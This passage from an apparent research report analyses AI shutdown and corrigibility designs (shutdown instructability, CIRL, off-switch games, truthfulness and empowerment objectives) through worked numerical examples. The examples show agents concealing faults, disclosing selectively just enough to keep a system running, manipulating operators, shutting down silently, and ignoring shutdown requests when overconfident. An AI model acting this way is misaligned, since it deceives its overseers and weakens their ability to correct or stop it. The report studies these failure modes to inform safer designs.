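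Wording can also influence consent without adding or removing information. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate". Since a doctor has to put the risk one way or the other, some people argue that deliberately choosing the more persuasive wording is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counters that a man on a crowded train cannot avoid bumping into people, but this does not entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, an agent has to describe a fault in some way, but this does not entitle it to choose the wording least likely to lead to shutdown. Vigilance rules out such wording only if the human then lets the agent run when they should not.

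Carey and Everitt could fairly answer that philosophers do not agree on what manipulation is. Shlomo Cohen argues that the concept has no sharp boundary and that manipulation is not typically bad, since it often makes social life easier. Some accounts seem to count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation. If a definition of human control had to exclude everything anybody calls manipulation, hardly any useful agent would satisfy it. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, one can instead identify the feature of an influence that seems objectionable and ask whether it really is a problem. Informed vigilance and conditional caution address concealment and threats in this way, without a general theory of manipulation.

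### What intention adds

Soares and colleagues ban attempts to manipulate or deceive, so the agent's intentions matter. Carroll and colleagues list four features that a definition of manipulation might use: intent, incentives, covertness and harm. Shutdown instructability uses only harm, measured by the human's expected utility.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives intention a fairly exact meaning for machines. Under its definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if it would find some other action just as good, provided that action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. The car's destruction is a side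 effect, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

The same test distinguishes two agents that both report "safe" when there is a fault. One is rewarded for running time. If the human were guaranteed to let the system run after an honest report, this agent would do equally well by reporting honestly, so it intends to keep the system running. The other agent says "safe" because an accurate report takes more effort. Given the same guarantee, it would still prefer the short report, so keeping the system running is a side effect. The human's expected utility is 0.45 with either agent.

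Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, build a definition of deception on this idea. One agent deceives another about a statement if three conditions hold:

- It intentionally causes the other's decision.
- The other falsely believes the statement.
- It does not believe the statement itself.

In their sense, an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement was false.

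They illustrate this with a war game in which a player is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and only that player knows which. A weak player would rather retreat than defend, but it cares more about not being attacked. It therefore defends, as a strong player would, and its opponent does not attack. The opponent gets 1 for attacking a weak player or not attacking a strong one, so its expected payoff from never attacking is 0.9. It would get 1 if the player were honest. Not attacking a player who always defends is still a good choice, but the weak player has deceived the opponent.

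The hidden-fault example has the same structure. When there is a fault, the agent intentionally gets the human to let the system run, because it wants running time. The human acts as if they had seen that there was no fault, but the agent knows there is one. The agent therefore deceives the human by this definition, even though the human is vigilant by Carey and Everitt's definition. Silence is also deception if the agent uses it for the same purpose, because the definition of deception does not require a false statement.

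A definition like this can prohibit misleading people while still allowing an agent to inform them. Sahbane and colleagues trained agents to play the war game and a second game in which a player can gain only by influencing its opponent's guess about a number. They compared path-specific objectives, which remove the agent's influence on the other player during training, with "shielding", which checks a policy in every possible situation and rejects it if it ever deceives. Both methods produced honest play in the war game. In the second game, the agent with the path-specific objective learned nothing, while the shielded agent learned to report the number honestly. These were tiny games against a fixed opponent, and checking every situation would be much harder in a realistic one.

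Intention is a poor guide to harm that an agent causes as a side effect. The agent that says "safe" to save effort does not deceive anyone under Sahbane and colleagues' definition, because it does not intend to influence the human's decision. Ward and colleagues also make intention depend on the agent's own model of the world. In another of their examples, Louis plans to kill his uncle but accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle, so he has not killed his uncle intentionally. Likewise, an agent that plans as if it could not influence the request cannot intend to influence it, whatever effect it actually has on the human. A behavioural definition at least takes the resulting losses into account.

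On the other hand, intention helps predict what an agent will do in new circumstances. If accurate reports became effortless, the agent that left out faults to save effort would no longer have a reason to do so, but the agent that wanted running time would still gain by hiding them. Carroll and colleagues add that a definition without intent may be too broad, since it could include a harmful action that a system tries once at random while learning.

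The choice between intention and behaviour is also less stark because intention can be tested through behaviour. Carey and Everitt count testability in favour of a behavioural definition, but Ward and colleagues give a behavioural test for intention as well. For example, a tester could guarantee that the system will run whatever the agent reports, and see whether the agent then begins to report faults. The test matches their original definition only if the agent adapts optimally to such changes, so it could misjudge an agent that adapts poorly. Testing for vigilance is also difficult, since the tester needs to know what is good for the human.

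Some definitions of deception do not mention intention. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. That seems to include the agent that says "safe" to save effort. A later survey with the same short title, *AI Deception* (2025), bases its definition on the study of signals between animals and describes AI deception as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system. The effort-saving agent fits this definition less clearly, because it benefits from writing a shorter report and not from the human's false belief.

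Michael Klenk, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also discusses, takes a position between the two approaches. He thinks someone can manipulate people without intending to mislead them, by influencing them without caring whether the method shows them any reason to do what the manipulator wants. An agent designed to be indifferent to the shutdown request may fit this description, unless something else gives it a reason to make its reports informative.

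## Rewarding or requiring the agent to keep the human vigilant

If indifference gives an agent no reason to make its reports informative, a designer can try to supply one. The agent might earn a reward when the human is vigilant, or it might have to choose among policies that ensure vigilance. Honesty or human power might also become objectives in their own right. Most of these repairs give the agent a stake in what the human thinks, so it matters what the agent could gain by influencing it. (The numerical examples in this section are original, except where they come from a named source.)

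### A bonus for vigilance

The most direct fix is to give the agent extra reward whenever the human is vigilant. The agent then has an instrumental control incentive on whatever determines the human's request, including their attention, beliefs and fears. This can be harmful because informing the human often isn't the best way to earn the extra reward.

Suppose that the supervisor in the hidden-fault example overlooks one plain warning in ten.

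| Policy | Probability that the supervisor is vigilant | Human's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Report faults honestly | 0.995 | 0.90 |
| Report nothing, and the supervisor lets the system run | 1 | 0.45 |
| Sound a terrifying alarm every day, and the supervisor always stops the system | 1 | 0 |

A lapse occurs when the supervisor overlooks an honest warning, which happens on 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% of occasions. An agent that stays silent or raises the alarm every day avoids this risk and earns the full bonus, because vigilance allows silence about such a rare fault and never forbids an extra shutdown request. The honest agent earns slightly less because it gives the supervisor information that they can fail to act on.

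Adding a task reward does not remove the problem. Suppose the agent earns 1 for running and a bonus b for vigilance, and the probability of a fault rises to 0.2. The agent earns 0.82 + 0.98b by reporting honestly, because the system runs whenever there is no fault and also on the 2% of occasions when the supervisor overlooks a warning. It earns b by raising the alarm every day, which is more than it earns by reporting honestly if b is greater than 41. A designer who sets a very large bonus so that vigilance always takes priority over the task may therefore get a frightened supervisor and a system that never runs.

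The designer could instead reward the agent for each true report of a fault. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for running loses it when it reports a fault, so the reward for reporting has to exceed 1. But then the agent gets more reward from a faulty system than from a healthy one. If it can damage the system, it can increase its reward by doing so and reporting the damage.

### Making vigilance a constraint

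Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm, constrained optimisation, that requires vigilance rather than rewarding it. Given a task reward R, it returns the policy with the highest expected R among those that meet the three conditions of shutdown instructability. By Proposition 19, it returns a shutdown instructable policy whenever one exists. This follows immediately, because the algorithm rejects all other policies. Unlike the guarantees for the indifference methods, this one does not assume that an agent with some other objective will happen to leave the human vigilant.

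If vigilance is a constraint, no amount of task reward can make up for a lapse in it, and the agent gets no extra reward for frightening the human. Suppose R is S, so that the agent earns 1 when the system runs and 0 when it stops. False alarms then reduce the agent's running time, so it has no reason to raise them if it can satisfy the constraint without them.

However, requiring vigilance with probability 1 is strict. If the supervisor overlooks one warning in ten, the algorithm rejects honest reporting, because it ensures vigilance only 99.5% of the time, but accepts total silence.

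### Concealment as the best permitted policy

Even with a perfectly attentive supervisor, the algorithm can choose concealment, because among the policies that satisfy the constraints it picks the one with the highest R. In the original hidden-fault example, with R = S, the agent gets 0.95 for honest reporting and 1 for silence. Silence satisfies the constraints because the fault probability of 0.05 is below the threshold of 1/11, so the algorithm chooses it, and the human gets 0.45 instead of 0.95.

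The constraint has more effect when faults are common. With a fault probability of 0.2, running the system without any information has an expected value of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so a human who lets an agent that never reports faults run is not vigilant. The agent therefore has to report some faults, but not all of them.

Suppose there are five equally likely kinds of fault, each with a probability of 0.04. The agent reports "danger" for some kinds and "safe" for the others, as well as when there is no fault. The human requests shutdown exactly when the report is "danger". (The different kinds matter because Carey and Everitt assume deterministic policies, so the agent cannot toss a coin to decide whether to report a given fault.)

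| Kinds of fault concealed | How often the system runs | Human's expected utility | Does the policy ensure vigilance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.8 | Yes |
| 1 | 84% | 0.4 | Yes |
| 2 | 88% | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 92% | −0.4 | No |

The algorithm picks the third row. After a report of "safe", the probability of a fault is 0.08/0.88 = 1/11, so continuing to run is worth exactly as much as shutdown, and a vigilant human may allow it. This choice gives the agent eight percentage points more running time but removes all the benefit the human got from having the system.

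Making faults more dangerous would not help the human much. Suppose a fault causes a loss of 100 instead of 10, and the agent can conceal any fraction of faults by randomising. It can then conceal only 4% of them, since 0.2 × 0.04 × 100 = 0.8. The human's expected utility is still 0, because the agent conceals faults until running the system is only just worthwhile.

### Bayesian persuasion

Economists have studied this kind of selective disclosure. "Bayesian Persuasion" (Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to carry out but must report the result truthfully.

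With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all the guilty and three sevenths of the innocent. It incriminates 60% of defendants, half of them guilty, and the judge convicts them all. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and draws the correct conclusion from it, but is right only 70% of the time, which is no better than acquitting everyone.

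In this report's own application of the model to shutdown, the agent is the prosecutor, the human is the judge, and letting the system run is the conviction. The agent makes its reports of "safe" just credible enough that the human lets the system run. Vigilance takes account of the agent's actual policy, so a vigilant human must meet the standard of a judge who knows how the investigation works. The model shows that even a vigilant human may gain nothing from the reports, because the agent decides what they reveal.

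The algorithm could instead require informed vigilance, the stricter condition that also takes account of what the agent has observed. An agent that knows about a fault must then make sure the human stops the system. Among policies that meet this condition, honest reporting keeps the system running longest, so the agent would no longer conceal faults or raise false alarms.

But the stricter condition covers only what the agent has found out, so the algorithm now rewards the agent for remaining ignorant. If the agent has to test for faults, the probability of a fault is 0.2, and there are five kinds of fault, the agent gains by choosing a test that detects only three kinds. It reports every fault it finds, the system runs 88% of the time, and the human again gets 0. This is even closer to the prosecutor's method, which relies on choosing the investigation rather than hiding the result.

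### Adding indifference to the constraint

The agent conceals faults because it scores higher when the human lets it run. Causal indifference removes that motive, so a designer might have the agent maximise its causal indifference score, subject to the same three conditions as before. These conditions must account for the agent's real effect on the human, even though the objective leaves that effect out. The agent therefore still needs a model of how its reports influence the shutdown request, but it no longer gains by making shutdown rarer.

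If reporting doesn't lower the agent's score, honest reporting and concealment now score the same, so the agent has no reason to conceal faults but also no reason to report them all. Suppose that, in the case with five kinds of fault, each report of "danger" lowers the score by 0.01. Reporting all five kinds lowers it by 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 on average, to 0.998. Reporting three lowers it by 0.12 × 0.01 = 0.0012, to 0.9988. Reporting only two would leave the human not vigilant. The agent therefore reports three, exactly as it did when it wanted running time, and the human's expected utility is 0.

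In this example, a difference of 0.0008 in the agent's score leaves the human 0.8 worse off. Carey acknowledges that the graphical tests in his thesis show only whether incentives are present, not how strong they are. Here even a measure of strength would mislead, because a very weak incentive causes most of the harm.

The agent may report even less to a more careful human. Suppose the supervisor works out that a system with a 20% chance of a fault is not worth running, and stops it unless the agent provides better information. An agent that wanted running time would have to provide it. An indifferent agent can stay silent, because a supervisor who always requests shutdown still counts as vigilant and the lost running time does not affect the agent's score. The human then gets 0 because the system never runs.

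If accurate reports brought the agent a small benefit instead of a small loss, the same design would make it report every fault, and the human would get 0.8. The combination of constraint and indifference therefore works well when informing the human is also the easiest way to do the task. A designer could try to arrange this, for example by making reports easy to write, but would have to arrange it for every fault the agent might find.

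### Needing to know what the human wants

Constrained optimisation also requires information that the designer probably doesn't have. Vigilance and caution both depend on U, the human's true utility, so applying the algorithm directly requires knowing U and having an accurate model of the environment. Carey and Everitt raise this objection themselves. A designer who knew U could build an agent to maximise it, and shutdown requests would be much less useful, although they might still help if the human's preferences changed. Soares and colleagues wanted corrigible agents partly as protection against mistakes in the agent's utility function, but an algorithm that requires the correct utility function as an input does not provide that protection.

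A mistaken estimate of U is especially harmful when the agent discloses only as much as it must. Suppose the designer believes that running with a fault gives the human a utility of −5, when the true figure is −10. With five kinds of fault and a total fault probability of 0.2, the agent can conceal four kinds, because the designer calculates the human's expected utility as 0.8 − 0.16 × 5 = 0, the same as under shutdown. The true expected utility is 0.8 − 0.16 × 10 = −0.8. If the agent reported every fault, the human's expected utility would be 0.8 whatever the designer believed.

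Deliberately overstating the harm would help here. If the designer enters any loss above 20, the agent cannot conceal even one kind of fault. But overstating the harm causes a problem when some faults are undetectable. Suppose 2% of apparently healthy systems have such a fault. Running an apparently healthy system is really worth 0.98 − 0.2 = 0.78, but with an estimated loss of 100 it seems to be worth 0.98 − 2 = −1.02. The constraint would then require the human to stop every system.

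Carey and Everitt reply that approximations may be enough. Several existing methods aim to approximate vigilance without full knowledge of the human's values. AI advisors could debate the merits of a plan, or developers could train an agent to describe the consequences of its plans in detail. Researchers could also use interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, to detect lies. To approximate caution, designers could penalise effects that are large or hard to reverse. Carey and Everitt see the definition as a precise target for these methods, but they expect some to fall short because it requires vigilance with certainty. They leave it to future work to determine what is close enough.

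The proof that shutdown instructable policies are beneficial suggests one way to judge this. Suppose that an obedient and cautious agent allows lapses with probability δ, and that no lapse leaves the human more than ℓ worse off than shutdown would. The human's expected utility is then at least −δℓ. If lapses happen 1% of the time and each causes a loss of at most 10, the expected loss is at most 0.1. If a lapse can cause a loss of 1,000, the expected loss may be as high as 10. The designer no longer needs to know the whole of U, but still needs an upper limit on the harm a lapse can do.

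This makes the circularity less severe, and a rough limit may be enough for a warehouse robot. It is less helpful for a powerful agent whose worst effects nobody can confidently bound. It also doesn't explain how to make lapses rare. Carey writes in his thesis that we still need a theory of how to ensure vigilance, and in particular of how to give an AI system an incentive to provide all the information its overseer needs. He adds that a system might be unable to explain its decisions even if it would benefit from doing so.

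### Truthfulness as a separate objective

A designer might avoid vigilance altogether and require honesty, which does not depend on the human's utility. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes an assistant with five separate scores instead of one reward. In order of priority, they are for:

1. waiting for the human's approval before acting
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
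4. avoiding actions with a large impact
5. doing the task

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that success at the task cannot compensate for a breach of the higher priorities. For example, if the task score lies between −10 and 10 and the impact penalty is 0 or 1, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy the paper's conditions. The truthfulness score is +1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise, so a lie lowers the total by 2 × 22 = 44. Lying could raise the total by at most 41, with 21 from a lower impact and 20 from the task, so an optimal assistant never lies.

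This rules out some of the worst behaviour that shutdown instructability permits. The assistant cannot report "safe" when there is a fault, and it cannot invent a story about deaths at a similar site to frighten a supervisor into stopping the system.

The assistant can still say nothing, since sending no message is not lying and earns the full +1 for truthfulness. The proof replaces each lie with a true statement or an empty message. It includes the caveat that a true message can omit crucial information, because the human may not see every detail of the situation. The response is to penalise irreversible actions that the human has not explicitly approved, but not to require the assistant to supply the missing information. If several true messages remain after the first four scores are applied, the assistant sends the one with the highest expected task score, given how the human is likely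 to respond.

In the hidden-fault example, suppose the task score rewards running time and the impact score is the same for silence and a report. The assistant waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and stays silent whether or not there is a fault. With a fault probability of 0.05, a vigilant human approves and gets 0.45, as under constrained optimisation. If the task score were the human's own utility, the assistant would report the fault, but its honesty would then depend on the designer specifying that utility correctly.

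The formal guarantees have the same gap. One theorem limits how often an assistant that has learned its scores imperfectly will act without approval, lie or take a high-impact action, but it doesn't cover omissions. Proposition 3 shows that the human benefits on average, but it assumes vigilance and caution. It also measures the benefit by the task score, so it offers little reassurance to a human whose interests differ from the task.

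The paper itself shows what can happen without vigilance. In its example, the assistant's action is always worth −2 to the human and shutdown is worth −1. An overseer who approves everything gets −2 from an assistant that is truthful, waits for approval and preserves the switch. (Caution fails here as well, since shutdown is worth less than 0.)

The paper extends its guarantees to interactions over many rounds, but the condition for net benefit is almost impossible to meet. The lowest expected task score in any round must be at least as high as the highest score possible in a single round, so every round must be expected to earn the maximum score. The formula then permits no error in the learned scores.

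Even so, a ban on lying could be very useful to a human who knows how to exploit it. Suppose the human in the hidden-fault example approves the action only if the assistant states that there is no fault. An assistant whose objective favors running time will make this statement whenever it is true. When there is a fault, it cannot make the statement, so the human stops the system. The human gets 0.95, the full value of honest reporting, although nobody required the assistant to volunteer anything.

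This strategy depends on the human knowing what to ask. A supervisor who has thought of only three of the five possible kinds of fault can require the assistant to rule out those three, and the assistant can do so truthfully while one of the others is present. The strategy would also have little effect on an indifferent assistant, which would lose nothing by staying silent. Truthfulness is easier to test than completeness. The paper suggests measuring truthfulness with checks in the style of TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Such checks can show that a system answers accurately, but not that it would mention a fault nobody had asked about.

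### Human power as the objective

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) makes the more ambitious proposal of building AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. It presents this as an alternative to giving a model a fixed set of values. An agent with this objective should care about omissions, because people can hardly correct a problem they don't know about.

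Whether it does depends on how the designer measures power. One simple measure is how well the human would do, on average, over a range of goals they might have and act on. Suppose the range contains two goals in the hidden-fault example. Under the first, running with the fault is worth −10, as before. Under the second, the human doesn't mind the fault and running is always worth 1. Honest reports are worth 0.95 under the first goal and 1 under the second, so the average is 0.975. If the agent always reports "safe", the average is (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725.

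By this measure, the agent has a reason to report the fault even when it is rare enough that the agent could stay silent and still satisfy vigilance. It also has a reason to report the fault to someone who does not currently mind it, because that person might have had the other goal. Neither constrained optimisation nor the non-obstruction theorem gives the agent a reason to do that.

But the measure is still an average, so the agent may trade information for other kinds of power. If concealing the fault let the agent provide a second machine worth 0.3 to either human, concealment would score 1.025 and honesty 0.975.

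Maximising a different measure would give the agent a worse incentive, to make mistakes more dangerous. One might say that people have power to the extent that their choices make a difference, and measure this as the difference between what they get when they choose well and what they get when they choose at random. In the hidden-fault example, an informed human gets 0.95 and one who tosses a coin gets half of 0.45, or 0.225, so the difference is 0.725. If the agent makes the fault more destructive, so that running with it is worth −100, the informed human still gets 0.95 but the coin-tosser gets −2.025, and the difference rises to 2.975.

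Empowerment is also hard to separate from manipulation. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that human goals are underdetermined and open to manipulation, and that there is no easy, principled way to distinguish changing people's goals well, by giving them information or advice, from changing them badly. An agent that measured people's power by how fully they achieved their current goals could increase it by giving them easier goals, as the chatbot does when it makes all its users fond of it.

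Averaging over a fixed range of goals removes that incentive, because the score no longer depends on what people actually come to want. But the agent then has no reason to avoid changing their goals as a side effect, and the designer has to decide which goals to include. Including too few leaves out things people may come to care about, while including every conceivable goal would give the agent as much reason to help people who want the fault to cause damage as to help those who want to prevent it.

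## Agents that pursue the human's own goals

A designer who rewards vigilance, truthfulness or human power has to define it first, and the agent then pursues whatever was defined. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, gives the agent an incentive to listen to people. The agent's objective is the human's utility, U, but it starts out uncertain what U is and has to learn this from the human's behaviour. A CIRL agent therefore needs only a prior, meaning initial probabilities for what the human might want, rather than U itself, which constrained optimisation needs as an input.

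In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell explained cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) using a person's morning routine. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their behaviour. A robot that adopted those goals as its own would wash its own face and then try to drink the coffee. A CIRL robot would make the coffee for the person while they wash. The person also knows that the robot is watching, and can act in ways that make their wishes clearer. CIRL is the simplest kind of "assistance game", in which a human and an AI system share a goal that only the human knows.

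### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) applied this approach to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action but does not know the action's value to the human, U_a. It can bypass the human by acting at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3, and that the human knows which.

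| Robot's choice | Action is good (0.7) | Action is bad (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +4 | −6 | 1.0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +4 | 0 | 2.8 |

Waiting is best because the human stops the robot only when the action is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting beats the next best choice by the smaller of what the robot expects to gain from good actions (here 0.7 × 4 = 2.8) and what it expects to avoid losing from bad ones (0.3 × 6 = 1.8).

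The argument depends on the human's decision carrying information. If the human flipped a coin, waiting would be worth half of 1.0, and the robot would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this holds whenever the human's choice is unrelated to U_a. A CIRL agent therefore keeps its off switch because it values the human's request as evidence, whereas an indifferent agent keeps it because it ignores its own influence on the request.

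### Stopping without telling anyone

In the off-switch game, the human already knows what the action is worth, whereas in the hidden-fault example only the agent can see whether there is a fault. If the system runs exactly when the human lets it, an agent that pursues U reports honestly, because honest reports are worth 0.95 and silence is worth 0.45.

But if the agent can also stop the system itself, it can say "safe" every day, shut down whenever it sees a fault, and score 0.95 without telling anyone. It may even prefer this, because reporting the fault and waiting scores only 0.90 if the supervisor overlooks one warning in ten. The agent could both report the fault and stop the system, but the report would not raise its score, and any penalty for writing it would lower the score.

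Silent stopping also satisfies the definition of shutdown instructability, because the agent would stop if asked, shutdown is worth 0, and the human never needs to request it. The human loses nothing as long as the agent is right about the fault and about what the human wants.

If the agent is unsure what the human wants, it has a reason to inform them of a fault. Suppose it assigns probability p to the human not minding the fault, in which case running with it is worth +1 to them instead of −10. When the agent sees a fault, running is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10, stopping is worth 0, and reporting the fault and letting the human decide is worth p. With p = 0.5, these values are −4.5, 0 and 0.5, so the agent reports. With p = 0.01, reporting is worth only 0.01 more than stopping, so an agent with a penalty above 0.01 for reporting will stop without telling the human.

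A CIRL agent therefore informs people to get a better answer from them, and it has less reason to do so as it becomes surer of the answer.

### When the agent stops at the right time

Carey and Everitt's Proposition 18 gives four conditions under which a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned, meaning that it shuts down whenever it should by the human's interests:

1. By the time of its second decision, the agent knows the human's values.
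2. That decision settles whether the system shuts down.
3. The human does not request shutdown when running on would be better.
4. The agent knows everything the human observed when making the request.

Under these conditions, the agent can compare running with stopping at least as well as the human can. Since it maximises the human's utility, it stops whenever stopping is better for the human.

The third condition has little to do with this. Carey and Everitt use it in their proof to show that a request is reliable evidence, but an agent that already knows the human's values doesn't need that evidence. The chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask breaks the third condition, since users who benefit from the conversation ask it to stop, but it is still shutdown aligned.

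That chatbot is also a problem for CIRL itself. Its users do as well on average as the honest chatbot's users, so an agent that maximises U has no preference between the two policies.

The four conditions concern what the agent knows, and none requires the human to know anything. Shutdown alignment by itself does not protect people who change their minds. Theorem 10, which shows when an aligned agent must also obey, assumes that the agent is uncertain about the human's values. This assumption is consistent with the first condition, despite appearing to contradict it, if the request resolves the uncertainty, as it does for the respectful chatbot. The agent then obeys because it has learned from the request what the human wants.

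### Manipulation that the agent thinks it can decode

In Carey and Everitt's Example 26, the agent strictly prefers to manipulate the operator. The operator is equally likely to want each of three actions, L = 0, 1 or 2, where 0 is shutdown. The agent chooses whether to manipulate the operator (D1 = 1), receives the request H, and then picks an action D2. Without manipulation, the operator requests the action they want. Manipulation adds 1 to the request of one kind of operator and 2 to that of another, wrapping around from 2 to 0. An agent that knows the operator's kind can subtract the shift and recover L.

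Shutdown is worth 0. Otherwise the operator's utility is

U = 2[D2 = L] − 1 + b·D1,

where the bracket is 1 if the agent picks the right action and 0 if it does not, and b is a bonus for manipulation. Since U is the operator's own utility, the bonus represents some real benefit that comes with being manipulated.

The printed figure and the text disagree about b. The figure sets it to 1. The text reports more than 2/3 for decoding the request correctly, which requires a positive bonus, and −2/3 for decoding it wrongly, which requires a bonus of 0. A small bonus comes close to both claims:

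| Policy | Expected U with b = 1 | Expected U with b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the operator alone and do as they ask | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Manipulate and subtract the right shift | 1.33 | 0.73 |
| Manipulate and subtract the wrong shift | 0 | −0.60 |
| Shut down at once | 0 | 0 |

For the last entry in the third row, suppose the agent thinks the operator is the first kind, but they are the second. An operator who wants 0 asks for 2 and gets 1. One who wants 1 asks for 0 and gets 2. One who wants 2 asks for 1 and gets 0, which is shutdown. The system runs with the wrong action in two of the three cases, at −0.9 each, so the average is −1.8/3 = −0.6.

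(The text also describes the second operator as one who reports accurately whatever the agent does. The policy it recommends for that operator, which adds 1 to the request, works only if manipulation shifts the request by 2, as in the figure.)

With the figure's bonus of 1, manipulation never leaves the operator worse off than shutdown, and the agent manipulates regardless of what it believes about the operator. Manipulation does real harm in the example only if the bonus is smaller, but the agent then needs more confidence to choose it. With a bonus of b = 0.1, the agent manipulates if it is more than 95% sure which kind of operator it faces. An agent that is 99% sure expects 0.72 from manipulation and 0.67 from honesty, so it manipulates.

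If that confidence is justified, the operator gains on average. If it comes from a mistake in the agent's prior, the operator gets −0.6, and asking for shutdown does not help, because an agent that expects the first kind of operator responds to "0" by carrying out action 2. An agent that left the operator alone and did as they asked would get 0.67 without knowing which kind of operator it had.

(Carey and Everitt say that the operator stays vigilant even when the agent has the wrong model. That is true for b = 1, when nobody is harmed. With a smaller bonus, an operator who wants shutdown asks for something else and suffers for it, which is a lapse. The agent is still obstructive for some other change that preserves vigilance, because it is disobedient.)

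### Mistaken humans and mistaken agents

Two further objections concern errors by the human and by the agent. Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a CIRL agent may ignore instructions from people who are not fully rational. The group included three of the four designers of the off-switch game, and the original paper on the game had already raised this point.

Suppose the human in the off-switch example makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 2.8(1 − e) − 1.8e = 2.8 − 4.6e, which is more than the 1.0 from acting at once as long as e is below 39%. But if the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, it will wait only for a human who errs less than about 7% of the time, and if it is certain, it will wait only for a human who never errs.

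Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard some of this as desirable. They say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. The example is persuasive because everyone agrees that a toddler shouldn't decide when to switch off the car. But a car that mistook an adult passenger's judgment for a toddler's would hide the switch for the same reason.

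Their analysis of human error assumes that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution and that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions as unrealistic and shows that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics of its beliefs about the action and the human. More recent work keeps the same trade-off. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) makes the robot uncertain about what the human prefers and whether they will act rationally. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) again finds that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what an irrational human wants.

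The other objection is that the agent's prior may be wrong. Carey made it in 2018, as did the website Arbital. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that its action is good and thinks that the human errs 5% of the time. The human asks it to stop. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is good falls only to

(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.84,

and acting is still worth about 2.4. The robot puts the request down to human error and carries on. If the figure of 99% was a design mistake and the action is in fact bad, the human has pressed the button in exactly the case it was for, without effect.

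Arbital calls its version of the objection the "problem of fully updated deference". An agent defers in order to learn, so once it has learned all it expects to learn from the human, it has no reason to defer, even if it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves note that an agent that cannot find out more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average reward were certain. If the human in the first example had no idea whether the action was good, the robot would still give the action a 30% chance of being bad, but it would act at once for an expected reward of 1.0.

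Not consulting the human is harmless if the agent is accurate, since the human cannot help it. But it is dangerous if the agent started from a prior that gave zero probability to what the human really wants. No evidence can raise that probability, so the agent can become very confident in the wrong answer and then stop listening to the human.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool, and that simply building today's systems as solutions to them would not meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe, because current methods cannot track the kinds of uncertainty that very advanced systems would need to. He therefore favours investing heavily in estimating uncertainty, especially about what people want. Better estimates would help with the overconfident robot, which should never have been 99% sure, but they don't give an agent a reason to obey once it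 is confident. He presents the theory as a guide to what safe interaction might look like, not as a method for achieving it.

Some later work explores other reasons to defer. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI system chooses between acting on its own and asking for oversight, and it learns from its rewards to ask when the risks are high. Its deference does not rely on uncertainty about the human's utility, which may disappear, but it does depend on the rewards, which a designer can also get wrong. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists uncertainty as one of three requirements, along with incomplete preferences, which Thornley also proposes, and non-Archimedean utilities, which allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another.

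### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. The human is still rational and shares a payoff with the assistant, but each may have private information.

In the paper's main example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The human knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system. The assistant knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

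| Human's version | Payoff from running old-style code | Payoff from running new-style code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

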